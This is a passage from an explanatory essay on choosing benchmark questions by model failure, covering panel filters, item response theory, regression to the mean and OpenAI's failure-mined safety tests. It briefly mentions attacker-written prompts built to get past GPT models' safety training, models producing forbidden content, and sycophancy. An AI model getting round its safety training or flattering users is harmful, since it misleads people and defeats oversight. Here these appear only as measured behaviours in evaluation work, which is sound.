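| any of the four fails | 740 | 61% | 61% each |
| an unrelated outside model fails | 290 | 43% | 43% each |
| an outside model with B's weak point fails | 290 | 52% | B 0%, C and D 52% |

(The unrelated outside model misses the common 140 and another 150 spread evenly over the rest.)

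Filtering with A's model makes A look much worse than three equally good rivals. Requiring all four models to fail treats them equally, but it discards every question that any of them can answer. The resulting test would not help someone choose between the four, although it could still show whether next year's models can do something that none of these can. That makes the requirement reasonable for Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers mainly wanted to track progress at the frontier.

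Keeping a prompt if any of the four models fails it is also fair here, and it preserves all four weak points, but it makes the test easier. Some builders choose a rule in between. According to a comparison in *KMMMU*, MMLU-Pro, a test drawn from text-only exams, removed a question only if more than four of eight models solved it. KMMLU-Pro, a set of Korean professional exams, removed a question only if at least four of seven small models solved it. Such rules are better than requiring every model to fail, but they would still remove every weak point in the chart example, because three of the four models solve each of those prompts.

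Filtering with the unrelated outside model gives the best result in the table for comparing the four, because it is fair and leaves plenty of room above and below the scores. This result depends on the outside model really being unrelated.

### Relatives of the filter

Few language models are entirely unrelated, because most have learned from much the same web pages and some from other models' output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models that Pham and colleagues tested, is an Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. If a benchmark builder filtered with it, other models from both companies might share its weaknesses.

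FACTS Parametric relies on this overlap. It requires every answer to appear in Wikipedia, on the assumption that all developers train on Wikipedia. So selecting facts that five open-weight models failed to recall probably makes the test harder for the ranked models too. This is fair as long as the overlap is about the same for every ranked model.

The problem arises when one company's models are more closely related to the filter than other companies' models are, as in the last row of the table. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all released open-weight models alongside their proprietary ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* doesn't name its five filters, so readers can't tell whether any of them is related to a ranked model. The builders would lose nothing by naming them.

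KMMMU-Adv offers some evidence that filtering questions with a model need not greatly lower the scores of other models in its family. Two Gemini 2.5 models helped filter its 627 questions, yet Gemini 3 Pro came first with 52.4% and Gemini 3 Flash second with 45.1%. GPT-5 scored 30.6%, Grok 4 25.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 24.5%. A newer generation can evidently answer many questions that its predecessor got wrong. But the Gemini models might have had a larger lead on unfiltered questions, and GPT-5 may have scored lower because GPT-5-nano helped choose the subset. Running the same models on a random sample of the original 68,214 questions could settle this.

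GPT-5's result on SEAL-0 supports the same conclusion, since four of the five models used as filters were OpenAI's. This evidence is weaker because the researchers tested no other company's models after release.

### Models outside the panel

Filtering with a panel of models prevents the test from favoring one member over another, but it can favor a model outside the panel. Suppose a fifth laboratory's model also solves 710 of the 1,000 chart prompts, including 40 of the 140 that all four panel members failed. It scores 29% on the strict panel's test and the four members score zero, although all five models solve the same number of prompts in the full pool.

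The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam don't clearly show how much this matters in practice. Grok 2 was not on the panel and scored 3.0%, lower than three of the four panel members in the table. The panel member o1 beat both Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Being left off the panel therefore brought no obvious benefit, but Grok 2 may just have been a weaker model. On SEAL-0, DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.4% without search, while all five filters scored zero. That gap is only six questions, and DeepSeek-R1 was also well ahead of the filters on the broader SEAL-Hard set.

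The mix of companies on a panel also matters. OpenAI supplied four of the six models that screened the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and Google and Anthropic supplied one each. If OpenAI's models share strengths, the exam contains fewer questions that draw on those strengths than it would if each company had supplied one model. This puts OpenAI's later models at a disadvantage too if they inherit those strengths. Otherwise the disadvantage matters less as companies retire the filter models, since nobody now uses this exam to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

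A builder can reduce these distortions by adding models from more companies to the panel or by requiring more models to fail each question. But both steps raise the share of faulty questions, because they remove sound questions and hardly any with a wrong answer key. Humanity's Last Exam went through two rounds of auditing, yet Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its public answers. A strict panel needs more human checking than a loose one, and that checking is slow and expensive in hard academic subjects.

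## The case against choosing test questions by failure

Bowman and Dahl argued in 2021 that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Language models had by then matched or passed human scores on the popular tests of language understanding, and Bowman and Dahl accepted that those tests had stopped working. But a test first has to measure the right skill, and keeping only the questions that models get wrong, whichever models those are, can make it hard without achieving that.

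### Four criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. A model that does clearly better on the test should really be better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language that the task involves, and it must not contain accidental clues that let a model score well without the skill.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. Some disagreements are legitimate. Most American English speakers would deny that a person who ate a burrito ate a sandwich, but pedants and regulators have argued otherwise.
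3. The test should be large enough and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. Of two otherwise equal models, the test should favour the one with less harmful social bias.

A failure filter makes a test harder, which makes differences between models easier to detect. It doesn't correct the labels or discourage bias, and it can make the test less valid by removing questions about skills that the task requires but the filter model already has.

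If a test is valid, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. A laboratory whose new model beats the old one on 250 failure-mined chart questions would expect it to do better on fresh charts too. It may not. The new model can gain on the failure-mined set by making fewer mistakes than the filter model, or just by making different ones, because the set contains few questions that would expose the new mistakes. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards developers for building models that are different but no better. A developer could even avoid the data that the filter model learned from, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. (They give no example of anyone doing this.)

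Bowman and Dahl don't have a ready replacement for choosing questions by failure, since every usual source of questions has faults. Questions drawn from naturally occurring text tend to test factual knowledge more than language skill. Experts write questions about the phenomena they already study, and crowdworkers write many repetitive, easy ones. Bowman and Dahl's most concrete suggestion is to start with crowdworkers' questions and have experts fill the gaps.

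### Competitions between systems

They do see a use for failures in what they call adversarial competitions, which organisers would run occasionally alongside an ordinary benchmark. Organisers would take several systems, ask people to find valid questions that each one gets wrong, and compare how hard this is for each system.

Bowman and Dahl don't specify a scoring rule, but a simple one would count how many valid questions people have to draft to find one the model fails. If a model solves 90% of the valid chart questions people write, they need ten drafts on average to find a failure. If it solves 95%, they need twenty. This score counts the drafts the model solves, whereas a failure filter discards them. People also look for each system's own weak points, so no single model is the target. The comparison is fair only if the people attacking each system are equally skilled and try equally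 hard.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* describes a recent relative of this idea, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, in which models set questions for one another and people settle the disputes. It is meant for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or check whole answers. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
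2. Every other model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or points to a specific error in it. The two models can then debate the alleged error for up to five turns each.
4. The remaining models vote on whether the error is real. If they are not unanimous, a person decides.

An answer counts as correct if nobody can show that it is wrong, so there is no answer key. A person only has to judge one alleged error, such as a counterexample to a step in a proof, which is much easier than checking the whole proof. Questions that every model solves stay in the test. A statistical model then gives each AI model one rating for answering questions and another for setting them.

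The researchers tried this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions, which received 2,464 answers. The adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they spent about 90 hours on the disputes.

The ratings for answering had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests. This is encouraging but an easy check to pass, because any sensible mathematics test would put GPT-3.5 well below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models, which a benchmark most needs to separate, clustered at the top. It is more encouraging that ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for a simple baseline. The rankings also barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human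 adjudicators.

The main risk is that an error goes undetected. About 4% of pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question were contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Most of the contradictory pairs involved weak models. Among frontier models the figure was at most 0.4%, although strong models could share a mistake that none of them detects.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar contest with 19 models. The idea came from a 1535 duel in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty mathematical problems. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro set the hardest problems. At least one of the previous top three solvers failed to solve problems from these two models, the newest entrants, more than three times as often as problems from the other models. Such a contest can therefore get harder as models improve.

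Choosing test questions by failure doesn't always work. In a game described in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), models could ask each other anything, but they mostly asked knowledge questions, which did little to separate the top models.

### How much a question reveals about a model

Another argument against failure filters comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. It gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

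P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 0.5. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

The information that a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions, so a higher total makes the test more precise. The table shows how quickly the information falls as a question becomes very hard or very easy for a model.

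| Solve probability | Information | Questions needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25a² | 1 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21a² | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09a² | 2.8 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475a² | 5.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099a² | 25 |

A question that the filter model solves 5% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it solves half the time, so it is a poor way to detect a small change in that model. It may still be excellent for diagnosis, which is why Reka valued its own model's failures.

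The chart example makes the trade-off clearer. The filter model solves 700 of the 1,000 prompts 90% of the time, 160 half the time and 140 never. Suppose that the laboratory's next model solves the same groups 99%, 90% and 50% of the time, and that a is 1 for every prompt. The average information per question is then:

| Questions kept | Number | About the current model | About the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
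| the whole pool | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| one attempt is wrong | 290 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| all four attempts are wrong | 150 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| the model solves it half the time | 160 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Questions kept after one failure are slightly worse than a random sample of the pool for measuring the current model, and questions kept after four failures are almost useless. Both sets are much better than the random sample for measuring a much stronger model. The case for filtering by failure therefore depends on how much models improve between the filtering and the test. If the next model is only slightly better than the current one, the questions that the current model solves half the time are best for detecting the improvement.

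### Choosing questions by information

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose questions by how informative they are instead of by whether models fail them. They estimated a and b for the questions in six public benchmarks from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, they update their estimate of its ability after each answer, then ask the remaining question that is most informative at that level. Weaker models therefore soon get easier questions than stronger ones.

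One study checked how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another test of the same skill. With ten questions chosen by the method, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when the test is short.

Choosing questions by information also avoids most faulty ones. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to match a wrong answer key, so a question with a wrong key tends to have low discrimination (a). It therefore provides little information, which depends on the square of a. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100 selected this way, compared with 0.75 per 100 selected at random.

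*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, points out that models tested with this method no longer take the same test, which makes them harder to compare directly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a model's share of correct answers may not be close to its share on the full benchmark, because the method picks informative questions rather than representative ones. The method also gives the same top difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models solved, so it can't rank those questions until stronger models have attempted them.

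In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) use the same principle to build a lasting set of questions. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when the user pushes back. They ran nine open-weight models 40 times on each candidate question and kept the question if at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time.

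This rule discards the questions that every model always fails, which are the ones a strict failure panel keeps. It also discards a question that eight models always pass and the ninth always fails. The ninth model's developer would want to see that question, so the rule suits measurement better than diagnosis.

If a new model is stronger or weaker than all nine, a search procedure writes new questions that the model passes about half the time. Wang and colleagues tested five new models on the four behaviours, and in 7 of the 20 cases the result fell outside the range of the original nine. These were small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no frontier models. A set of questions chosen near the limit of today's models evidently needs new questions added too.

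*Ask-E* (2026) turns a similar rule into a test of question writing. A model talks to two solvers, then writes a question for them, and succeeds only if exactly one answers correctly. Humanity's Last Exam would have rejected most such questions, because one of the models had solved them.

### Checking the benchmark instead of each question

A builder can also check for headroom without selecting individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what happens to individual answers when a customer moves from one OpenAI model to the next. They took 30 random questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks and ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on each question. For each of three subjects, they chose the benchmark with the largest share of questions on which at least one model's accuracy was between 10% and 90%.

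They thus used the range from 10% to 90% to choose benchmarks. They took either all the questions or a random sample from each benchmark, without regard to any model's answers. This gave them 900 questions, and they ran each model 50 times on every one.

Average accuracy on the instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new model was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. A set made from GPT-5.4's failures would have shown many of the gains but left out most of the losses.

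### Questions that people can answer

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) uses people's answers to tell hard questions from bad ones. Its measure, AdvScore, counts a question as adversarial only if people of above-average skill are more likely to answer it correctly than models of above-average skill.

For each question, they use item response theory to estimate the probabilities that people and models answer correctly, then subtract the models' probability from the people's. They reduce the result if expert humans differ in their chances of answering correctly, since this may be a sign that the question is ambiguous. For instance, the answer to "What is a capital of Georgia?" could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. They increase the result if the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The score is μ(1 + κ)/(1 + δ), where μ is the gap between people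 and models, δ is the experts' disagreement and κ is how well the question separates test-takers.

Sung and colleagues applied this to four datasets meant to challenge models. AdvQA, which they created themselves, had an average score of 0.31, and TrickMe had 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means skilled models did better on them than skilled people. Both had been negative since 2022.

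These comparisons depend on which people answer the questions. AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came only from crowdworkers, which may explain some of the difference. The measure also requires people who can answer the questions. That requirement is reasonable for general knowledge, but a builder of research-level mathematics questions might find only a handful of suitable people, and the measure would never count a question that no person can answer yet.

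### When models solve nearly everything

The best reply to all these objections is that, without a filter, much of the effort of writing questions is wasted. In Xu and Wu's trial, only 2 of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro and 8 of the 30 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had any model scoring between 10% and 90%. Someone who wrote new questions like those in MMLU-Pro could expect about one in fifteen to be useful for comparing these models. Trying to write hard questions doesn't fully solve the problem. The models in *MathDuels* were trying to defeat each other, but 39% of their valid problems were solved by every other model.

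Builders of conventional benchmarks have also had to check that their tasks leave models room to improve. Bowman and Dahl recall that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a 2019 language test, left out most of the tasks that researchers submitted because the model BERT already matched crowdworkers on them.

Bowman and Dahl admit that large unselected tests are expensive. They estimate that 500,000 simple language questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, if crowdworkers earn $15 an hour and need at least a minute to write a question and 45 seconds to label it. Labelling accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that total. A filter can greatly reduce the number of questions people have to label, though not the number they have to write. If only 5% survived, the total would fall to about $170,000. Some of the saving would have to be spent on extra checks, since faulty questions tend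 to survive the filter.

The estimate also assumes that anyone fluent in the language can write the questions. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per published question, not counting other costs. At that rate, 500,000 questions would cost $100 million, and few builders could afford to spend most of that on questions that models already solve.

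## What selection on failure does to scores

A failure filter can save a builder a lot of labelling, but it changes what a score means. A model that gets 40% on a failure-mined set may be just as good as one that gets 50%, and a new version that appears to gain 40 points may not have improved at all. Basic probability theory can explain where these errors come from and how large they can be.

### How far the filter model's score falls

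Suppose the filter model's solve probability follows a Beta distribution across questions. Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(2,2) is a symmetrical hump centered on 50%, so the model almost always solves a few questions, almost never solves a few others, and is somewhere in between on most.

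If the model solves a question with probability p, it fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The height of the Beta(a, b) curve at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two gives pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏ⁻¹, which is proportional to the Beta(a, b + k) curve. Each required failure therefore adds one to b, and the kept questions have a mean solve probability of a/(a + b + k).

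For Beta(2,2), the filter model's expected score on a fresh re-run is 2/5, or 40%, after one failure and 2/8, or 25%, after four. A builder can also keep a question if any of four attempts is wrong, as SimpleQA did with four different models. This rule drops only the one question in seven for which all four attempts are right. The expected score is then (E[p] − E[p⁵])/(1 − E[p⁴]), or about 46%, where E means the average over the pool.

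| Keep the question if | Share of the pool kept | Filter model's score on the original attempts | Expected score on a fresh re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| one attempt is wrong | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| all four attempts are wrong | 14% | 0% | 25% |
| any of four attempts is wrong | 86% | 42% | 46% |

The zeros in the third column are true by construction, so a developer that compares them with a new model's score will find a gain even if the new model is no better. For example, if the developer retested the old model under a new name after a one-failure filter, it would score about 40%, and the developer would report a 40-point improvement.

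The score falls from 50% to 40% because the kept questions are harder on average than the pool. The size of the drop depends on how much solve probabilities vary between questions. For any distribution of solve probabilities with mean μ and variance σ², requiring one failure lowers the expected re-run score by σ²/(1 − μ). If every question had the same solve probability, the variance would be zero, the filter would select questions purely by luck, and the expected re-run score would equal the pool's. If the model always solved some questions and never solved the others, the re-run score would be zero again.

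The chart example is between these extremes. The filter model's expected score is 71% on the whole pool. It falls to about 36% if the benchmark keeps the prompts the model failed on a single attempt, and to about 3% if it keeps only those the model failed on all four attempts, because nearly all of those are prompts it can never solve. If the benchmark keeps every prompt the model failed at least once in four attempts, the expected score is about 55%.

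### The gap that a re-run leaves

Suppose a rival model is exactly as good as the filter model, in that its solve probabilities have the same mean and variance across the pool. Let r be the correlation between the two models' solve probabilities. If r is 1, the same questions are hard for both models, while if r is 0, a question's difficulty for one model doesn't help predict its difficulty for the other.

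Suppose two equally good models each have a chance of answering correctly that varies across questions with mean μ and variance σ², and the two models' chances have correlation r. On the questions that the filter model failed once, the other model's expected score is μ − rσ²/(1 − μ). If the chances follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, this is 50 − 10r percent. The filter model's expected score when it retries those questions is 40%, which is 10(1 − r) points lower, even though the models are equally good.

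At a correlation (r) of 0.8 the gap is two points, and at 0.5 it is five. If the filter requires four failures in four attempts, the gap grows to 25(1 − r) points, assuming the rival's expected solve probability rises linearly with the filter model's. If one wrong answer in four attempts is enough, the gap is only about 4(1 − r) points under the same assumption. A strict filter therefore puts its own model at a much greater disadvantage than a loose filter does.

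The formula also reproduces the 52-point gap in the earlier example of four laboratories, where every model either always or never solved each prompt. The variance there was the maximum possible for models that solve 71% of the pool, and the correlation between any two models was only about 0.27. Real models are probably more strongly correlated, but even a gap of a few points is enough to reorder closely matched models, as may have happened to Reka Core.

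A developer's next model is also a rival in this sense. Suppose it is no better than the old one overall and the correlation is 0.9. It scores about 41% on the failure-mined set, which looks like a gain of 41 points over the old model's recorded failures but only one point over a fresh re-run of the old model. Comparing with the re-run removes nearly all of the error for a closely related model, but less for one that works very differently. To remove the rest, the developer needs questions chosen without regard to the old model's answers.

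These formulas assume that the attempts at a question are independent once its solve probability is fixed. A configuration error, such as an output limit that is too low, breaks that assumption, because a re-run with the same settings would fail on the same questions.

### Regression to the mean

The rise from the recorded 0% to 40% is an example of regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme tend to be lucky or unlucky ones, and the luck is usually closer to average on a second try.

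*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) gives an example from SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load for a task. Its builders ran agents on 87 tasks with and without skills. Skills raised the success rate by 16.6 points on average but lowered it on 13 tasks. Other researchers then began designing ways to switch skills off where they seemed to do harm.

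Zhang and Long reanalysed 7,554 of the public runs to see whether the losses were real. They sorted the runs into 1,421 groups, one for each combination of agent set-up and task. Each group had at most three runs with skills and three without. With so few runs, one unlucky failure can look like a drop of 33 points.

For each of the 1,202 pairs with at least two runs with skills and two without, they set aside one of each. They used the remaining runs to select pairs, then checked how those pairs did on the runs they had set aside. They averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

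| Pairs selected because | Effect of skills in the selecting runs | Effect in the runs set aside | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent did well without skills | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |
| skills seemed to lower the score | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |

In the first group the apparent harm almost disappears. Many of these pairs qualified because the agent had been lucky in its runs without skills, which made the runs with skills look bad by comparison. In the second group some harm remains, just as a failure-mined set contains hard questions as well as ones the model missed by bad luck. Zhang and Long warn against treating the ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 as the fraction of the harm that is real, because something else, such as a temporary server fault, could have affected several runs of the same kind.

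Zhang and Long also tested a rule that loads skills only when the agent's success rate without them is below 80%. The rule beat always loading skills by 2.9 points when it was scored on the same runs it used to make its choices. They then shuffled the labels within each pair, so that "with skills" and "without skills" no longer meant anything, and the rule appeared to gain 4.5 points. On runs set aside for scoring, it gained 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

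A small calculation shows where the false gain comes from. Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time with or without skills. It will pass all three runs without skills 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Whenever that happens, the rule selects the runs without skills and the task gets a perfect score, although the agent's true success rate is still 70%. Luck alone therefore adds about ten points on average to the score for such a task. A benchmark builder who chooses questions because a model failed them, and then counts those same failures in the model's score, makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

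The effect is much smaller when people select on an average over many questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study the opposite bias, in which the model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the two joint leaders' scores of 79.2%. This is far less than the 40 points above because each leader's score averages 500 results, while a one-failure filter judges each question on a single attempt. Even so, 7 of the 13 new records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous one by less than 0.9 points.

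Bad luck is only one reason a new model does better on an old model's failures. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%. Cacioli then counted the questions on which the change was too large to be noise, leaving out those that both versions always got right or always got wrong.

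The old version solved 454 of the remaining questions at most about a fifth of the time. The new version did better on 163 of these and worse on none. The old version solved another 187 at least four-fifths of the time, and the new version did better on none of these and worse on 105. A developer who had kept only the first group would have seen improvements and no declines.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since a question that a model almost never solves has little room to get worse. But with ten attempts at each question, luck can't account for most of the changes. The typical reliably changed question moved by 50 percentage points. The two versions really did find different questions hard, so a fresh re-run of the old one would have left much of the one-sided gain in place. Two small Qwen models showed the same pattern, with an overall gain of 2.8 points. (All four models have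 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may change less from version to version.)

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

Selection on failure is common in safety tests, where the score is usually the share of responses that break no rule. Modern models follow the rules on nearly every ordinary prompt, so a builder who wants to see differences between models has to look for prompts that lead them to break the rules.

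OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that the company's recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content. The test therefore gave little sign of further progress, so OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a harder set based on conversations with users. The conversations cover several languages and usually run to many turns. A language model grades the final response in each conversation, and the score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow.

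The GPT-5 card called these conversations "representative of production data", but later cards call them representative of challenging examples from that data. OpenAI now says it built the set around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". It warned in the GPT-5.2 card, and has repeated many times since, that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

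OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares five generations of its reasoning models on the set. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
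| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

The simple average of the eight categories rises from 91.6% for GPT-5.1 to 95.3% for GPT-5.2, then falls to 93.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If selection were the only influence, the models whose failures supplied the prompts should score lowest and later models higher. GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 would fit that pattern, but OpenAI identifies the source models only as "existing models", so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from selection. The later declines show that a benchmark built from earlier models' failures can still reveal a new model's faults, though OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 similar to its predecessors except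 on gore.

Scores for OpenAI's faster chat models have changed more. The August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports these scores for sexual content: 88.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 83.6% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 98.9% and 97.0% for two later updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, and 91.4% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores are comparable only within one system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, gives GPT-5.5 Instant 82.7% on hate, while the August card gives it 100%. Its gore score fell from 70.3% to 60.4%. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it tests the latest versions of older models. A developer that wants to show progress over a year therefore has to re-run the old models each time, as OpenAI does.

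OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the Production Benchmarks and the warning. It reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. OpenAI acknowledges the selection effect in another test, which uses fixed prompts that attacking models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn patterns in one attacker's prompts, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

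### Fixing old failures while making new ones

A new model can do much better on the old model's failures and still fail more often overall. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, and the old model fails 200 of them, or 2%, which the developer keeps as a safety test. The new model fails only 80 of those 200, but it also fails 147 of the 9,800 prompts that the old model passed, for a total of 227 failures.

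| Prompts | Number | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure-mined set | 200 | 200 (100%) | 80 (40%) |
| discarded prompts | 9,800 | 0 (0%) | 147 (1.5%) |
| whole pool | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 227 (2.27%) |

The error rate falls by 60 points on the failure-mined set but rises from 2% to 2.27% in the whole pool. There are 49 discarded prompts for every kept one, so an error rate of 1.2% on the discarded prompts would cancel the 120 repairs.

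The old model's 2% error rate on the whole pool needs no correction, because the developer didn't choose the pool by looking at that model's answers, but its rates of 100% on the kept prompts and 0% on the others do. Suppose that on a re-run the old model fails 120 of the 200 kept prompts and 80 of the others, for the same total of 200. The error rate on the failure-mined set would then fall from 60% with the old model to 40% with the new one. This comparison is fairer, but it still wrongly favors the new model.

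Chance could explain why the new model looks worse in the table. It repaired 120 failures and added 147, a difference of 27 with a standard error of about 16. The developer would need several times as many prompts to be confident about whether it is really worse, but can already be sure that errors haven't fallen by anywhere near 60%.

Selecting on failure doesn't always make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's August card reports results on simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI also built around the failings of existing models. The share of responses that broke its policy rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm when it tried the new model with real users, and it said it would investigate the difference.

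In another case, results from a test set and from real use agreed. OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke it. The sycophancy score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to GPT-5's main model. In early trials with users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI describes the test messages as resembling ordinary traffic, which may be why the results were close.

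### Estimating the ordinary error rate

A builder can recover the overall error rate by keeping two things that filters often throw away: the size of the pool and a random sample of the discarded prompts. If the filter keeps a share w of the pool, then

overall error rate = w × (error rate on kept prompts) + (1 − w) × (error rate on discarded prompts).

In the safety example, w is 0.02, and the new model's overall error rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1.5%, or 2.27%. The builder can't estimate the second term by reweighting the 200 kept prompts, because they contain no information about how the new model handles the other 9,800.

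The builder doesn't have to run all of those. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 15 failures and give an overall estimate of 2.27%, plus or minus about 0.7 points. That is too imprecise to tell 2.27% from 2%, but it would rule out 0.8%, which would be the overall error rate if the new model had made no new mistakes.

The sample can be smaller when failures are common. In the chart example, if the filter model were re-run, it would solve about 103 of the 290 kept prompts and 607 of the 710 discarded ones, for a total of 710 out of 1,000, which is its true average. If the laboratory ran 100 of the discarded prompts instead of all 710, it would know the overall score to within about five points.

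The calculation works for both a new model and an old one, provided the builder runs them on the same prompts. The estimate applies only to the pool, so if the pool consists of conversations that users complained about, the result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

OpenAI has tested a more direct method, which skips the failure filter altogether. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists selection bias among the weaknesses of conventional safety tests and proposes replaying ordinary conversations instead. It works like this:

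1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Delete the model's last response from each, and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Use a language model to grade the new responses for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast for the new model.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and see how accurate the forecast was.

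In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts from replayed conversations with the tests of challenging prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which they describe as real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

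The result rests on only thirteen cases, and OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but it was also evaluating the established tests it uses when deciding whether to launch a model. This is the best direct evidence that improvement on past failures can be a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

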